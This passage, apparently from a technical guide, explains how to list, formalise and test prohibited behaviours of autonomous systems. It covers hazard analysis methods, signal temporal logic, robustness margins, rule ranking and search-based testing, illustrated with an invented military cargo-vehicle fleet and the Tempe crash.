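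The team can turn an entry into a rule by inverting it, so that the planner "must not" command "drive off" in that context, or "must" command it when an ambulance is waiting. Limits can be set later, when the team makes the entries measurable. Until then, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in place of the number of seconds.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". That is plausible for the ways a command can go wrong, but the list can still be incomplete because the team has to think of the contexts. If nobody remembers the mechanic who lifts a toolbox off a broken-down vehicle, the list will not cover him. Control diagrams also tend to leave out purely physical relationships, such as the distance between objects. The invented fleet's diagram wouldn't show the width of the loading yard, even though it may determine whether a vehicle that backs up to make room hits a loader.

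### From entries to causes

In the last step, the team writes causal scenarios, which explain how each behaviour on the list could occur. Testers can turn many of these scenarios directly into tests.

The *STPA Handbook* describes an aircraft that has just landed with its automatic brakes armed. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, so the aircraft keeps rolling even if no part has failed.

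For the entry about driving off during loading, the invented fleet's team might describe a scenario in which the soldier stops to untangle a strap, the weight on the cargo bed stays the same for ten seconds, and the planner registers loading as complete. In another scenario, the fleet software orders the vehicle to make room for its neighbour. A third might start in training, where the planner learned that creeping forward saves time. The team would also look for ways the vehicle could move without any command, such as through the leaking brake. To cover attacks, it would consider whether an adversary could produce the same fault, for instance by sending a false "loading complete" message.

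Writing scenarios is the least structured part of the method. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so reviewers can check for gaps. The second aim suggests that reviewers had found it hard to tell whether a set of scenarios was complete.

The search for causes takes longer when software learns its behaviour, because some of the important decisions, such as rewarding short delivery times in the invented fleet, are made before anyone switches the system on. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces an extension called DeepSTPA, in which analysts also examine control actions during development and model the machine-learning functions in finer detail. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. This comparison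 comes from the same paper that proposes the extension, and analysts who examine more control actions will almost inevitably find more ways for them to go wrong. A team could reasonably use DeepSTPA for components that learn and ordinary STPA for the rest of the vehicle.

### Methods with other starting points

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the system's components. Analysts list how each component can fail, trace the effects and possible causes, and then score the severity, likelihood and chance of detection to produce a risk priority number. For the invented vehicle, they would list a pressure leak in the parking brake and trace it to the vehicle rolling during loading. FMEA is thorough at finding broken hardware, but it could miss the crouching soldier, because the detector meets its specification when it ignores him. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation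 of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes FMEA as less effective for interactions between components and for software flaws.

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed for the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with a known accident or hazard and work down to the combinations of events that could cause it. For the invented fleet, the top of the tree might be "vehicle moves during loading". One branch would require both that the detector misses the person and that the planner commands "drive off". Another would require only the leaking brake. Analysts look for the smallest sets of events that are enough to produce the accident. This makes the tree useful for examining an entry already on the list, but it is little help in finding new entries because analysts must identify the accident or hazard before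 they can build the tree.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late" to the system's intended behaviour. Engineers devised the method for chemical plants, where a team might apply "reverse" to the flow in a pipe. The invented vehicle is meant to stand still at a stop with the brake on. The team might apply "less" to the braking force and consider the vehicle creeping down a slope, or apply "early" to its departure and consider it leaving before the loader has finished. This resembles the third step of STPA, but a HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. It can therefore miss an intention that was wrong from the start, such as the rule that makes a vehicle back up to let another pass. Any analysis that begins by breaking the system into functions has a similar weakness, because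 the breakdown does not help analysts find functions that are missing or unsafe as designed (Thomas, 2024).

Misuse cases come from security and software engineering. Designers usually write use cases, which are short accounts of how somebody uses a system to get something done. A misuse case is a similar account of somebody doing something the designers want to prevent. For a hypothetical cargo vehicle on the base, a thief might stand in front of it because he knows it will stop, while a second thief takes a crate. A tired soldier might tape over the tailgate switch. Misuse cases are quick to write, and people without engineering training can contribute. But each one needs somebody who misuses the system, so they would miss the leaking brake and the pedestrian who crosses the road where it suits her.

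### What comparisons of the methods found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 16 master's and five bachelor's students, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. The students applied FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA to the control software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They all used paper templates so that differences between software tools wouldn't affect the results. The experimenters measured effectiveness by the number of different software safety requirements each technique produced, and efficiency by the time it took.

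STPA produced more requirements than the other two methods but took these inexperienced analysts longer. The students found no method significantly easier to apply, understand or use. The result favours STPA, but each group had only seven students, and the experiment counted software requirements, the kind of result STPA was meant to improve. A team looking for worn seals and broken wires might have got a different ranking. The count also does not show how many accidents the extra requirements would prevent.

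A case study from Lund University in Sweden, however, found that the two methods gave similar results. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver or brakes when a crash is imminent, and compared the results with an earlier STPA analysis of the same system. One system is not enough to overturn the experiment, but the study suggests that STPA's advantage depends on the system and perhaps on how liberally the analysts interpret "failure". If they count "does not recognise a crouching person" as a failure of the detector, they will find it with FMEA too.

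Most other comparisons favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson and colleagues compared it with the standard safety assessment process for civil aircraft on a wheel brake system. STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so the result needs independent support. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* provides some. It concludes that, for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems, STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of a system goes wrong.

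Combining methods may be the practical choice. In *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system*, Xia, Xi and colleagues (2022) propose using STPA together with HAZOP and fault trees for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. They found that STPA led to requirements for avoiding component failures and also covered people's wrong decisions and interactions between components. The team for the invented fleet could use STPA on the planning software and its interactions with people, then FMEA on the brakes and wiring. Working through misuse cases with some soldiers would take an extra afternoon. Two methods may produce the same entry, but losing a little time to duplication is better than missing the entry.

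### No list is complete

A sceptic could say that drawing up the list gives false comfort. People can list only the behaviours they think of, and the one that kills someone may not be among them. Managers may treat a long list as proof that the team has thought of everything.

A list of prohibited behaviours is worth writing even though it can't prove a system safe, because some accidents, like the one in Tempe, come from dangers that people already knew about. If the danger had been listed, the software's designers and testers could have read what Uber's operators knew. An outside reviewer could also have criticised the entry, which is difficult when the prohibitions exist only in people's heads. A team still has to search for behaviour that nobody listed, and it can use the list to check which discoveries are new.

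Drawing up the list can also reveal a missing hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise checking for one when an analyst using STPA writes down a dangerous command that does not lead to any of the agreed hazards. Suppose someone on the invented fleet's team worries that a vehicle might drive off with a soldier's rifle in the cargo bed. None of the four hazards covers a stolen or lost weapon, so the team has to add one.

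Reviewers can spot an incomplete list fairly quickly by sorting its entries by trigger. If every entry begins with a broken part or a lost signal, the list covers only a faulty system and needs entries for normal operation too. The Tempe vehicle reported no failure on its last trip, and the hypothetical vehicle that backs into a loader while making room for its neighbour is doing what its designers programmed it to do.

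Design teams can easily leave out entries for other people's behaviour because they don't control it. They may be more likely to do so if they assume that everyone follows written rules. The median in Tempe had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, but it also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. If everyone in the list for the invented fleet waits behind the yellow line, the list may be missing entries.

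The system's own safety manoeuvres also need entries, since a manoeuvre that prevents one accident can cause or worsen another. Uber's engineers were concerned that false alarms would make the vehicle swerve or brake violently, so they programmed it to delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The vehicle did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the vehicle sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the vehicle hit the pedestrian.

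The NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. An STPA table for the "brake" command would have covered this problem in two rows, one for braking too late and one for not braking at all. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that both systems could run together. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and allowed the vehicle to brake to reduce the force of a crash.

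Leveson and Thomas advise teams to list a behaviour even when a safeguard already deals with it, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The invented vehicle's runtime monitor cuts power to the wheels whenever the tailgate is open, which protects a person who is loading. But if a loose latch shakes open while the vehicle is crossing a busy road, the same monitor will stop it in front of a truck, so the list also needs an entry for stopping in the path of traffic.

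## Wording each prohibition so that a test can detect a breach

Two testers watching the same stop of a hypothetical cargo vehicle could disagree about whether it broke the rule "must not move while a person is loading or unloading it". One might ignore a creep of two centimetres that the other counts as movement, or they might disagree about whether a soldier standing at the tailgate with empty hands is loading. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, explains that a test case needs an expected outcome as well as starting conditions and inputs. Its example is a restaurant robot that must stay below 0.8 metres per second and must not crash into people. Testers can check the speed with one instrument, but the rule against crashing leaves them to decide whether brushing someone's sleeve counts.

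### Turning words into measurements

Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, suggest that whoever commissions a system should list the nouns and verbs that matter to its task, and that the developer should then disclose which sensors will recognise each one. For a robot that guards a factory, "person" becomes a person-shaped blob on an infrared camera, and "security pass" becomes a radio tag detectable within ten feet. When they worked through this example, they found that the robot would confront the same person repeatedly, because the list had no verb for keeping track of someone.

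For the invented fleet, a "person loading" could be defined as anyone with any part of the body in the cargo bed or within two metres of the tailgate. This loading zone travels with the vehicle, so it covers the mechanic who lifts a toolbox off a vehicle with a flat tyre. It also covers passers-by, who could hold up a vehicle in a busy yard. A loader who goes to fetch another crate leaves the zone before loading is over, so the team might treat loading as continuing until the zone has been empty for 30 seconds. A longer delay would protect slower loaders but lengthen every stop.

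"Moving" is hard to define in a way that a test can measure. Wheel sensors don't detect a vehicle sliding on ice with its wheels locked. An outside position tracker would detect the slide, but its readings jitter even when the vehicle is parked, so a speed limit of zero would cause constant false alarms. If the team allows 5 centimetres per second to absorb the jitter, a vehicle could creep at 4 centimetres per second for 25 seconds and travel a metre without breaching the limit. The rule therefore also needs a limit on total distance, perhaps 5 centimetres per stop.

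Testers should record what actually happened with instruments independent of the vehicle, such as overhead cameras. If they relied on the vehicle's own detector to establish whether a person was present, the soldier crouching behind the tailgate would be missing from the test record too, and the stop would be scored as a pass. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) identifies supplying information about the true state of the scene as the main difficulty in scoring physical robots automatically. A simulator already holds the true position of everything, which may be one reason 43 of the papers that Chur and colleagues sorted concern simulation and only 13 concern real-world testing. But simulators reproduce friction and sensor noise imperfectly, and these determine whether a vehicle creeps or overlooks someone.

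The sampling rate also affects whether a test detects a breach. A tracker that takes one reading a second can miss a lurch lasting 0.4 seconds. At ten readings a second, a vehicle moving at 50 centimetres per second travels only 5 centimetres between readings.

Finally, the team needs a tolerated rate, since no finite test can confirm "never". In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense advises programs to document their risk tolerance and specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. The rate should be measured per stop, because a five-minute stop at ten readings a second produces 3,000 readings, and a rate per reading would make a dangerous lurch look negligible. Suppose the base tolerates one breach in a million stops, which for this fleet means one in 20 years. If the tracker falsely reports movement at one stop in 10,000, it will produce about five false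 breaches a year, so somebody will have to review the recording of every alarm.

### Safety invariants and temporal logic

A safety invariant is a property that a computer can calculate from a system's data and that must always hold for the system to count as safe. A speed limit is a simple invariant. Others depend on time or earlier events. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must stop fully within two seconds after someone engages its emergency brake.

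Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its main operators, as *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) defines them, are "always" (throughout the rest of the recording), "eventually" (at some point in it) and "until" (one condition holds until another becomes true). The invented fleet's prohibition becomes "at all times, if a person is in the loading zone, speed is zero", or in symbols:

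G (p → v = 0)

G ("globally") means "always", p means "a person is in the loading zone", the arrow means "if … then", and v is speed. In practice, the team would replace "v = 0" with "v ≤ 5 cm/s" and add the 30-second delay and the distance limit.

The emergency-brake rule is G (b → F[0,2] v = 0), where b means that somebody has engaged the brake and F[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds". A robot that stopped for an instant and then drove on would satisfy this formula, so the designers would have to add that the robot must stay stopped.

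These formulas belong to signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. It goes back to a 2004 paper by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic on monitoring continuous signals. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites that paper and a 2010 paper by Alexandre Donzé and Maler on how robustly a signal satisfies a formula.

The operators do not always match everyday English. In the formal sense, "The vehicle stays still until the loader signals" not only prohibits moving early but also requires the signal to come eventually, so a vehicle that waits all night for a loader who has gone home breaks the rule. An "if … then" rule holds automatically whenever the "if" part is false. If the loading zone stayed empty at 600 of 1,000 test stops, all 600 would count as passes, although only the other 400 tested the prohibition.

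Reviewers may misunderstand a rule even when it is worded precisely. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether given rules would always make a team win a simple game of capture the flag. On average they judged 45% of the rules correctly, with three answers to choose from. They tended to accept rules as valid, so they did well on the valid ones and badly on those that allowed the team to lose. Presenting the rules as indented English or decision trees instead of formulas made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better but were often overconfident.

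The game's rules, at 17 to 49 symbols each, were longer than the fleet's prohibition, so reviewers might find the fleet's formula easier. But a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that the formula is right. The team could also run the formula on a few recordings for which everyone agrees whether the vehicle broke the rule, including one of a soldier returning with a second crate.

### How narrowly a vehicle keeps a rule

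A pass-or-fail check gives the same result for a vehicle that stood still and one that almost reached the limit. The margin between the vehicle's behavior and the limit, which researchers call robustness, distinguishes the two cases. It is positive when the vehicle keeps the rule and negative when the vehicle breaks the rule, and its size shows by how much.

For the speed condition, the margin is the limit minus the speed. An "if … then" rule holds if either its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true, so its margin is the larger of two numbers: how far the person is outside the zone and how far the speed is below the limit. An "always" rule takes the smallest margin in the whole recording, because a single bad moment is enough to break it. Here is an invented trace with a limit of 5 centimetres per second:

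| Time (s) | Person's distance outside the zone (cm) | Speed (cm/s) | Limit minus speed | Margin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | −15 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | −10 (inside) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −30 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −40 | 8 | −3 | −3 |
| 5 | −40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The smallest margin is −3, so the vehicle broke the rule by 3 centimetres per second. If the tracker had missed the reading at four seconds, the stop would have passed with a margin of 1. A speed of exactly 5 centimetres per second would give a margin of zero, which counts as a pass under the convention in *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control under nested signal* (2025). The last column mixes distances with speeds, so the size of each margin depends on the units, but its sign does not (in metres, the 60 in the first row would be 0.6).

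Margins can also help engineers see why a system fails. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) plots runs of a simplified drone model by their margins for battery charge and altitude. The drone's software sometimes withheld the emergency parachute even though the battery was critically low. These breaches clustered where a low battery coincided with the software's altitude restriction, which pointed to the faulty logic. Testing found 80 distinct breaches before a patch and none after it, although untested inputs could still cause one.

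### The robot arm

The Department of Defense guidebook uses the example of a robot arm that must grasp a tool without hitting anything else, and describes two mistakes that systems engineers without expertise in autonomy can make when they write the requirement. They may specify the behaviour in so much detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to decide. The result can be a ban on contact that rules out grasping the tool, or an incomplete list of objects to avoid. Or they may strike out the behaviour as "untestable" or "not specific enough" and keep only a high-level requirement, from which the designer can't work out what the arm should do. A contract for the invented fleet that required only "safe operation around personnel" would have this second defect.

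Elsewhere the guidebook recommends specifying what a system should do, not how, and using measurable goals where possible. It also advises teams to check requirements for conflicts and document the operating constraints they assume.

For the arm, a team following this advice might write that the gripper may touch the tool, and that no other contact may exceed a stated force. The exception for the tool removes the contradiction, and applying the limit to every other object, listed or not, closes the loophole. The rule should also treat the tool as part of the arm once the gripper holds it, because the tool can then strike something. If the arm has to lift the tool off a bench, the force limit must allow for the tool scraping against the bench.

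### Forbidding some actions or permitting only some

The improved wording names the object the gripper may touch instead of the objects it must avoid. Designers can likewise list either the actions a system must not take or the only actions it may take.

Some rules for drones already take the second form. *SAFLITE* (2024), which describes a tool for testing autonomous systems, includes a policy on when a drone may switch into flip mode. The drone must be tilted less than 45 degrees to the side, be above ten metres, have enough throttle and already be in one of two named flight modes. In one test case, a drone at 20 metres switches to flip mode in the middle of a mission. It is high enough, but mission mode is not one of the two permitted modes, so the switch is a breach, and nobody had to foresee what might go wrong if a drone flipped during a mission to classify it as one.

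A list of permitted actions also blocks useful ones that its writers forgot. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes revising the list as evidence accumulates, much as US regulators first approve a drug for limited uses. Regulators would certify each use together with its context. In the paper's example, a delivery drone that loses its wireless connection must land where it is, possibly on a delivery robot. The danger is greater in a city than in a suburb because concrete buildings weaken the signal. A regulator could permit suburban flights first, or permit city flights only if the drone lands on designated roofs.

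A second weakness of permitted lists is that they control only what the software commands. The invented fleet's list might allow "drive off" only when the zone is empty, the tailgate is shut and the loader has signalled, but a vehicle with a leaking brake rolls without any command. A permitted action, such as backing up a metre to make room in a crowded yard, can also do harm in a situation nobody considered. The team would do better to use a permitted list for commands and keep the prohibition on movement, whatever causes it.

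### When two prohibitions conflict

Sometimes a system can't obey all its rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A "rulebook" then ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the highest rule first and uses a lower rule only to break ties.

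Suppose one of the invented vehicles is blocking an ambulance while a soldier stands in its cargo bed. It must not move during loading, and it must not block an ambulance. It has three options:

| Option | Movement with the soldier aboard | Ambulance's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stay until loading is finished | 0 m | 90 s |
| Pull forward at once | 3 m | 5 s |
| Sound a warning, let the soldier step clear, then pull forward | 0 m | 15 s |

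If the loading rule ranks higher, it rules out pulling forward immediately. The other two options tie on movement, so the vehicle uses the ambulance rule to choose between them and sounds the warning. If the ambulance rule ranks higher, the vehicle pulls forward immediately with the soldier aboard.

A strict ranking allows no trade-offs. With the loading rule on top, any movement that counts as a violation outweighs any delay to the ambulance, even an hour. The team can soften this by giving small movements a score of zero, as the 5-centimetre limit does. It can also leave two rules unranked, as Censi and colleagues do where they want developers to choose. Leaving safety rules unranked is risky, because testers then have no agreed standard for judging the choice.

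The scoring also affects what a system does once a breach is unavoidable. If a speeding rule scores only 0 or 1, a car already over the limit does not improve its score by slowing down a little. Censi and colleagues prefer to score how long the car speeds and by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Such a rule would have favoured hard braking in Tempe, where Uber's software did not allow it once a crash was unavoidable.

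The choice of ranking is partly a moral one. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle, so it crosses a double line because avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane. If another vehicle is coming the other way, the example rulebook makes the car hit the obstacle instead, because avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault ranks above avoiding those caused by others. A ranking by expected injuries could give a different answer. They think national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set such priorities. On a military base, the commander would at least need to approve the ranking before the trials. Otherwise a developer could excuse almost any breach afterwards by claiming that another rule was more important.

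### The vehicle that never moves

Each prohibition needs to be paired with a measure of whether the system does its job, because a vehicle with a dead battery would never breach the loading rule. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes "reach the goal" among its example rules, alongside keeping clear of pedestrians. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues require their guard robot to cover the whole factory within a set time and detect new equipment with a given probability, while raising no more than one false alarm in a stated number of patrols.

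For the invented fleet, the companion measure might be that a vehicle drives off within 60 seconds of the loader's signal at 95% of stops. Suppose one version of the software breaches the loading rule at two stops in 10,000 and completes all ten of its daily stops. Another version has no breaches but completes only six, because it waits for every passer-by. The second version may not be safer overall, because the base might send out ordinary trucks, which carry their own risks, to make the remaining deliveries. Reporting both numbers lets the base weigh them.

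Testers should take the two measurements from the same runs of the same software. Otherwise a developer could tune one version to be cautious and another to be fast, and no single vehicle would have achieved both results. Testers should also fix the set of stops in advance, because a vehicle could lower its breach rate by skipping crowded yards, and its delivery count might hardly change if it replaced them with easier stops.

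### What invariant checks have found in real software

Zizyte and colleagues tested robots at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. They replayed recordings of normal operation, altered values in the messages passing between parts of the software, and looked for crashes as well as broken invariants. Their table covers nine systems, five of them proprietary and unnamed. The "complex" checks depend on time or on earlier events:

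| System | Bugs found | Invariant violations | Of these, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uncrewed ground vehicle | 27 | 22 | 11 |
| B, search-and-rescue robot | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, robotics middleware | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| D, robotics middleware | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E, human-assistance robot | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ArduPilot, drone software | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Fetch, warehouse robot | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| TurtleBot, wheeled robot | 5 | 2 | 0 |
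| Niryo One, robot arm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The invariant violations make up 38 of the 75 bugs, and a check for crashes alone would have missed them. The total is approximate because the researchers estimated the number of distinct bugs for some systems, and because their text and table disagree on systems B and C. The text describes every bug in B and one of the three in C as invariant violations.

More than half of the 38 came from System A, the only proprietary system whose developers supplied a concrete safety specification. The specification is a plausible reason, though one vehicle is not enough to prove it. For the other proprietary systems, the testers had to infer rules from functional specifications or normal behaviour, and they acknowledge they may have missed properties the developers intended. Inferred rules can still be useful. When nobody had stated how often a component should send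 messages, the testers flagged gaps much longer than normal, such as three times the longest normal gap. In System A, such a check led them to potential infinite loops.

Several violations involved speed limits that seemed easy to check. More than one system accepted negative speeds, presumably because the software tested only whether the number was below the limit, so −100 would pass a limit of 5. In ArduPilot, the drone's actual speed exceeded the limit while its speed along each axis stayed within it. The invented fleet's tracker could make the same error. A vehicle moving at 4 centimetres per second north and 4 east is travelling at about 5.7, over the limit of 5.

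Detecting a breach helps only if someone acts on it. Testers reported that System E's arm could hit the system's own body, but the developers did not fix the fault. The arm later hit the body during use, which damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

More recent work suggests that a standard set of limits misses many faults. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic flaws in ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source drone program. Such flaws often cause no crash and follow no common pattern, so no single pass-or-fail check can detect them all. The researchers used language models to propose possible flaws, write a test for each one and check the resulting log for that specific flaw. They then confirmed the flaws by hand.

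One flaw in the PX4 autopilot appears when an operator changes the altitude of the drone's home position during flight. The drone keeps flying towards a target calculated from the old altitude but uses the new altitude to check whether it has arrived, so it can circle a waypoint indefinitely without registering its arrival. It could do this while staying within its speed limit and hitting nothing, so rules on speed and collisions could miss the fault. A rule that the drone must eventually register each waypoint would catch it.

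## Searching for harmful behaviour that nobody listed

Written rules and hazard analysis cover only what somebody has thought of. Testers therefore also run the system many times, mostly in simulation, under conditions that a computer or a statistical plan picks, and examine whatever goes wrong.

Testers still need something to measure. With the invented cargo fleet, they could record every contact with a person, every movement during a stop and the length of each stop. The Department of Defense describes outlier detection, in which software flags results far from the average, such as a stop four times the usual length. Somebody then has to review the flagged runs and decide whether each oddity matters. Even broad measures miss whatever the simulator leaves out. If it doesn't model rifles, it can't show testers that a vehicle drove off with one in the cargo bed.

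### Designed experiments

If the fleet's testers try rain, darkness and a slope one at a time, they will never see a failure that needs rain and darkness together. In a designed experiment, they vary several factors at once, following a plan that lets them estimate each factor's effect by regression from few runs. A common plan is an orthogonal array, in which every pair of settings from any two factors occurs equally often.

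*Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a simulated uncrewed vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The vessel had to find another vessel in distress, starting from the position given in the distress call. The researchers counted a missed detection as harmful emergent behaviour when the conditions gave no obvious reason to expect it. They were looking for failures to do a job, but the method also works for forbidden acts.

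They began with 12 factors at two values each. Six described the surroundings: wind, waves, visibility, and the other vessel's heading, speed and distance from its reported position. The rest were the search range, the camera's angle and resolution, the size of the other vessel, whether GPS was on, and whether the searching vessel made a special manoeuvre to observe. The researchers made 16 of the 4,096 runs needed to try every combination. Six factors appeared to matter, and the regression accounted for 93% of the variation in the results. That percentage is weak evidence, because fitting 12 effects to 16 results would account for about 80% on average even if the results were random. A plan this small also can't separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of two others.

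For the second round, the researchers kept the six factors that described the surroundings, gave each five values, and made 25 runs with each camera setting. The low-resolution camera missed the vessel once and the high-resolution camera seven times. Few people would have expected the high-resolution camera to do worse, and the researchers did not look for the cause.

The researchers then did sets of eight runs under conditions close to those where experts were unsure of the outcome. With the high-resolution camera, six of the eight runs failed. Three further sets, each centred on one of those failures, produced eight, seven and four failures out of eight, so the failures covered a large region of the test conditions.

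With the low-resolution camera, one of the eight runs failed, and it had the best visibility in the range. To measure the region of failure around that run, the researchers shifted all six conditions by 10% of their ranges, then repeatedly halved the shift. Every run with a shift of 0.16% succeeded and every run with a shift of 0.08% failed. For wind speed, 0.16% is about 0.03 metres per second. Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure within the area they searched at 0.8 to 1.6%, which is right if the region is narrow along only one condition. If it is equally narrow along all six, it fills less than one ten-billionth of the area, and eight runs would have been very unlikely to hit it. Neither figure is a failure rate at sea, because some conditions are far more common there than others.

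The study took 259 runs, against the 52,315 that the researchers calculated for trying every combination. Changing one factor at a time from the default settings would have found none of the failures. However, the smaller plan assumed that interactions among several factors were negligible, and one high-resolution follow-up that ran all 64 combinations revealed such interactions. Forty of those 64 runs failed. Widely spaced values can also miss failures that occur only within a narrow range of conditions. Haugen and colleagues recommend the method for systems that are not safety-critical, when resources are limited. The invented fleet's testers could use it for a first scan, but they would need further testing before letting soldiers stand behind a vehicle.

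### Covering every pair of conditions

Combinatorial testing gives up on estimating effects and only ensures that certain combinations occur at least once. Testers vary the same kinds of factor and record whether each run passes. Suppose the invented fleet's testers choose five factors with three settings each:

- light (day, dusk or night)
- ground (dry, wet or icy)
- slope (level, nose down or nose up)
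- the loader's posture (standing, bending or crouching)
- a neighbouring vehicle (none, parked or arriving)

There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, so there are 90 two-way combinations to cover. Each run covers 10 of them at once. The smallest orthogonal array for these factors has 18 runs, but testers who only need each two-way combination to occur at least once can manage with 11:

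| Run | Light | Ground | Slope | Loader | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Level | Standing | None |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Nose down | Bending | Arriving |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Nose down | Bending | Parked |
| 4 | Dusk | Icy | Level | Bending | Parked |
| 5 | Dusk | Wet | Nose up | Standing | Parked |
| 6 | Dusk | Wet | Nose down | Crouching | None |
| 7 | Day | Icy | Nose up | Crouching | Parked |
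| 8 | Dusk | Dry | Nose up | Crouching | Arriving |
| 9 | Night | Wet | Level | Crouching | Arriving |
| 10 | Night | Icy | Nose down | Standing | Arriving |
| 11 | Night | Icy | Nose up | Bending | None |

If the vehicle backs into people whenever the loader is crouching and a neighbour arrives, runs 8 and 9 will expose the fault. But suppose instead that the vehicle can't stop after backing up to make room for a neighbour, because it is nose-up on an icy slope. Each pair of these conditions (ice, a nose-up slope and an arriving neighbour) occurs in at least one run, but no run has all three. The 11 runs cover 110 of the 270 three-way combinations, or 41%.

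How much this matters depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a typical failure. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined fault reports from several kinds of conventional software. One or two conditions triggered 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the software, and no failure required more than six. Vehicles that learn from data may not follow this pattern. Running each combination once will also usually miss a fault that appears at only one in ten such stops.

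### Fuzzing

Fuzzing feeds the system random or corrupted inputs, so it relies less on the testers' choice of settings. Testers look for crashes, broken rules or near-collisions. The Department of Defense describes a related technique, automatic domain randomisation, which developers first used to train machine-learning models. It varies surroundings such as light and terrain, and it alters the system itself by adding sensor noise or weakening actuators. People still set the ranges, so if the fleet's simulated loaders are never shorter than 1.6 metres, a million random runs will include no one shorter.

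Purely random runs also rarely reach unusual places. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), notes that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a popular driving simulator, together contain only two roundabouts. Many fuzzers therefore use earlier results to guide the search. For example, a fuzzer might keep the two runs that came closest to a collision and mix their settings to try to produce new runs that are more dangerous than either.

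This can produce crashes that reveal little about the system under test. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 accidents found by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that steers the surrounding vehicles. Those vehicles were to blame for 151 of the accidents. With DriveFuzz, another tool, the surrounding vehicles were to blame for 10 of 31. In a third study, which started vehicles at random positions and kept them at constant speed, the surrounding vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. Li and colleagues argue that a fair test must leave the car some safe response that its brakes and engine can carry out.

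Testing only the hardest situations can miss failures in easier ones. Most of the eight open-source autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not reliably pass easier tests after passing a harder one, though engineers often assume that a system will. The invented vehicle might wait for a loader 20 centimetres from its tailgate but drive off when one is standing a metre away, because the planner applies a different rule at that distance.

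### Finding the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing tries to avoid absurd scenarios by preferring probable ones. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. At each moment of a simulated run, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pilot's slow response. The algorithm earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for each unlikely choice. In effect, among the sequences of disturbances x₁, x₂, … xₙ that end in failure, it looks for the one with the largest

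log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

where p is the probability of each disturbance, given what has happened so far. When a run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives partial credit for getting close.

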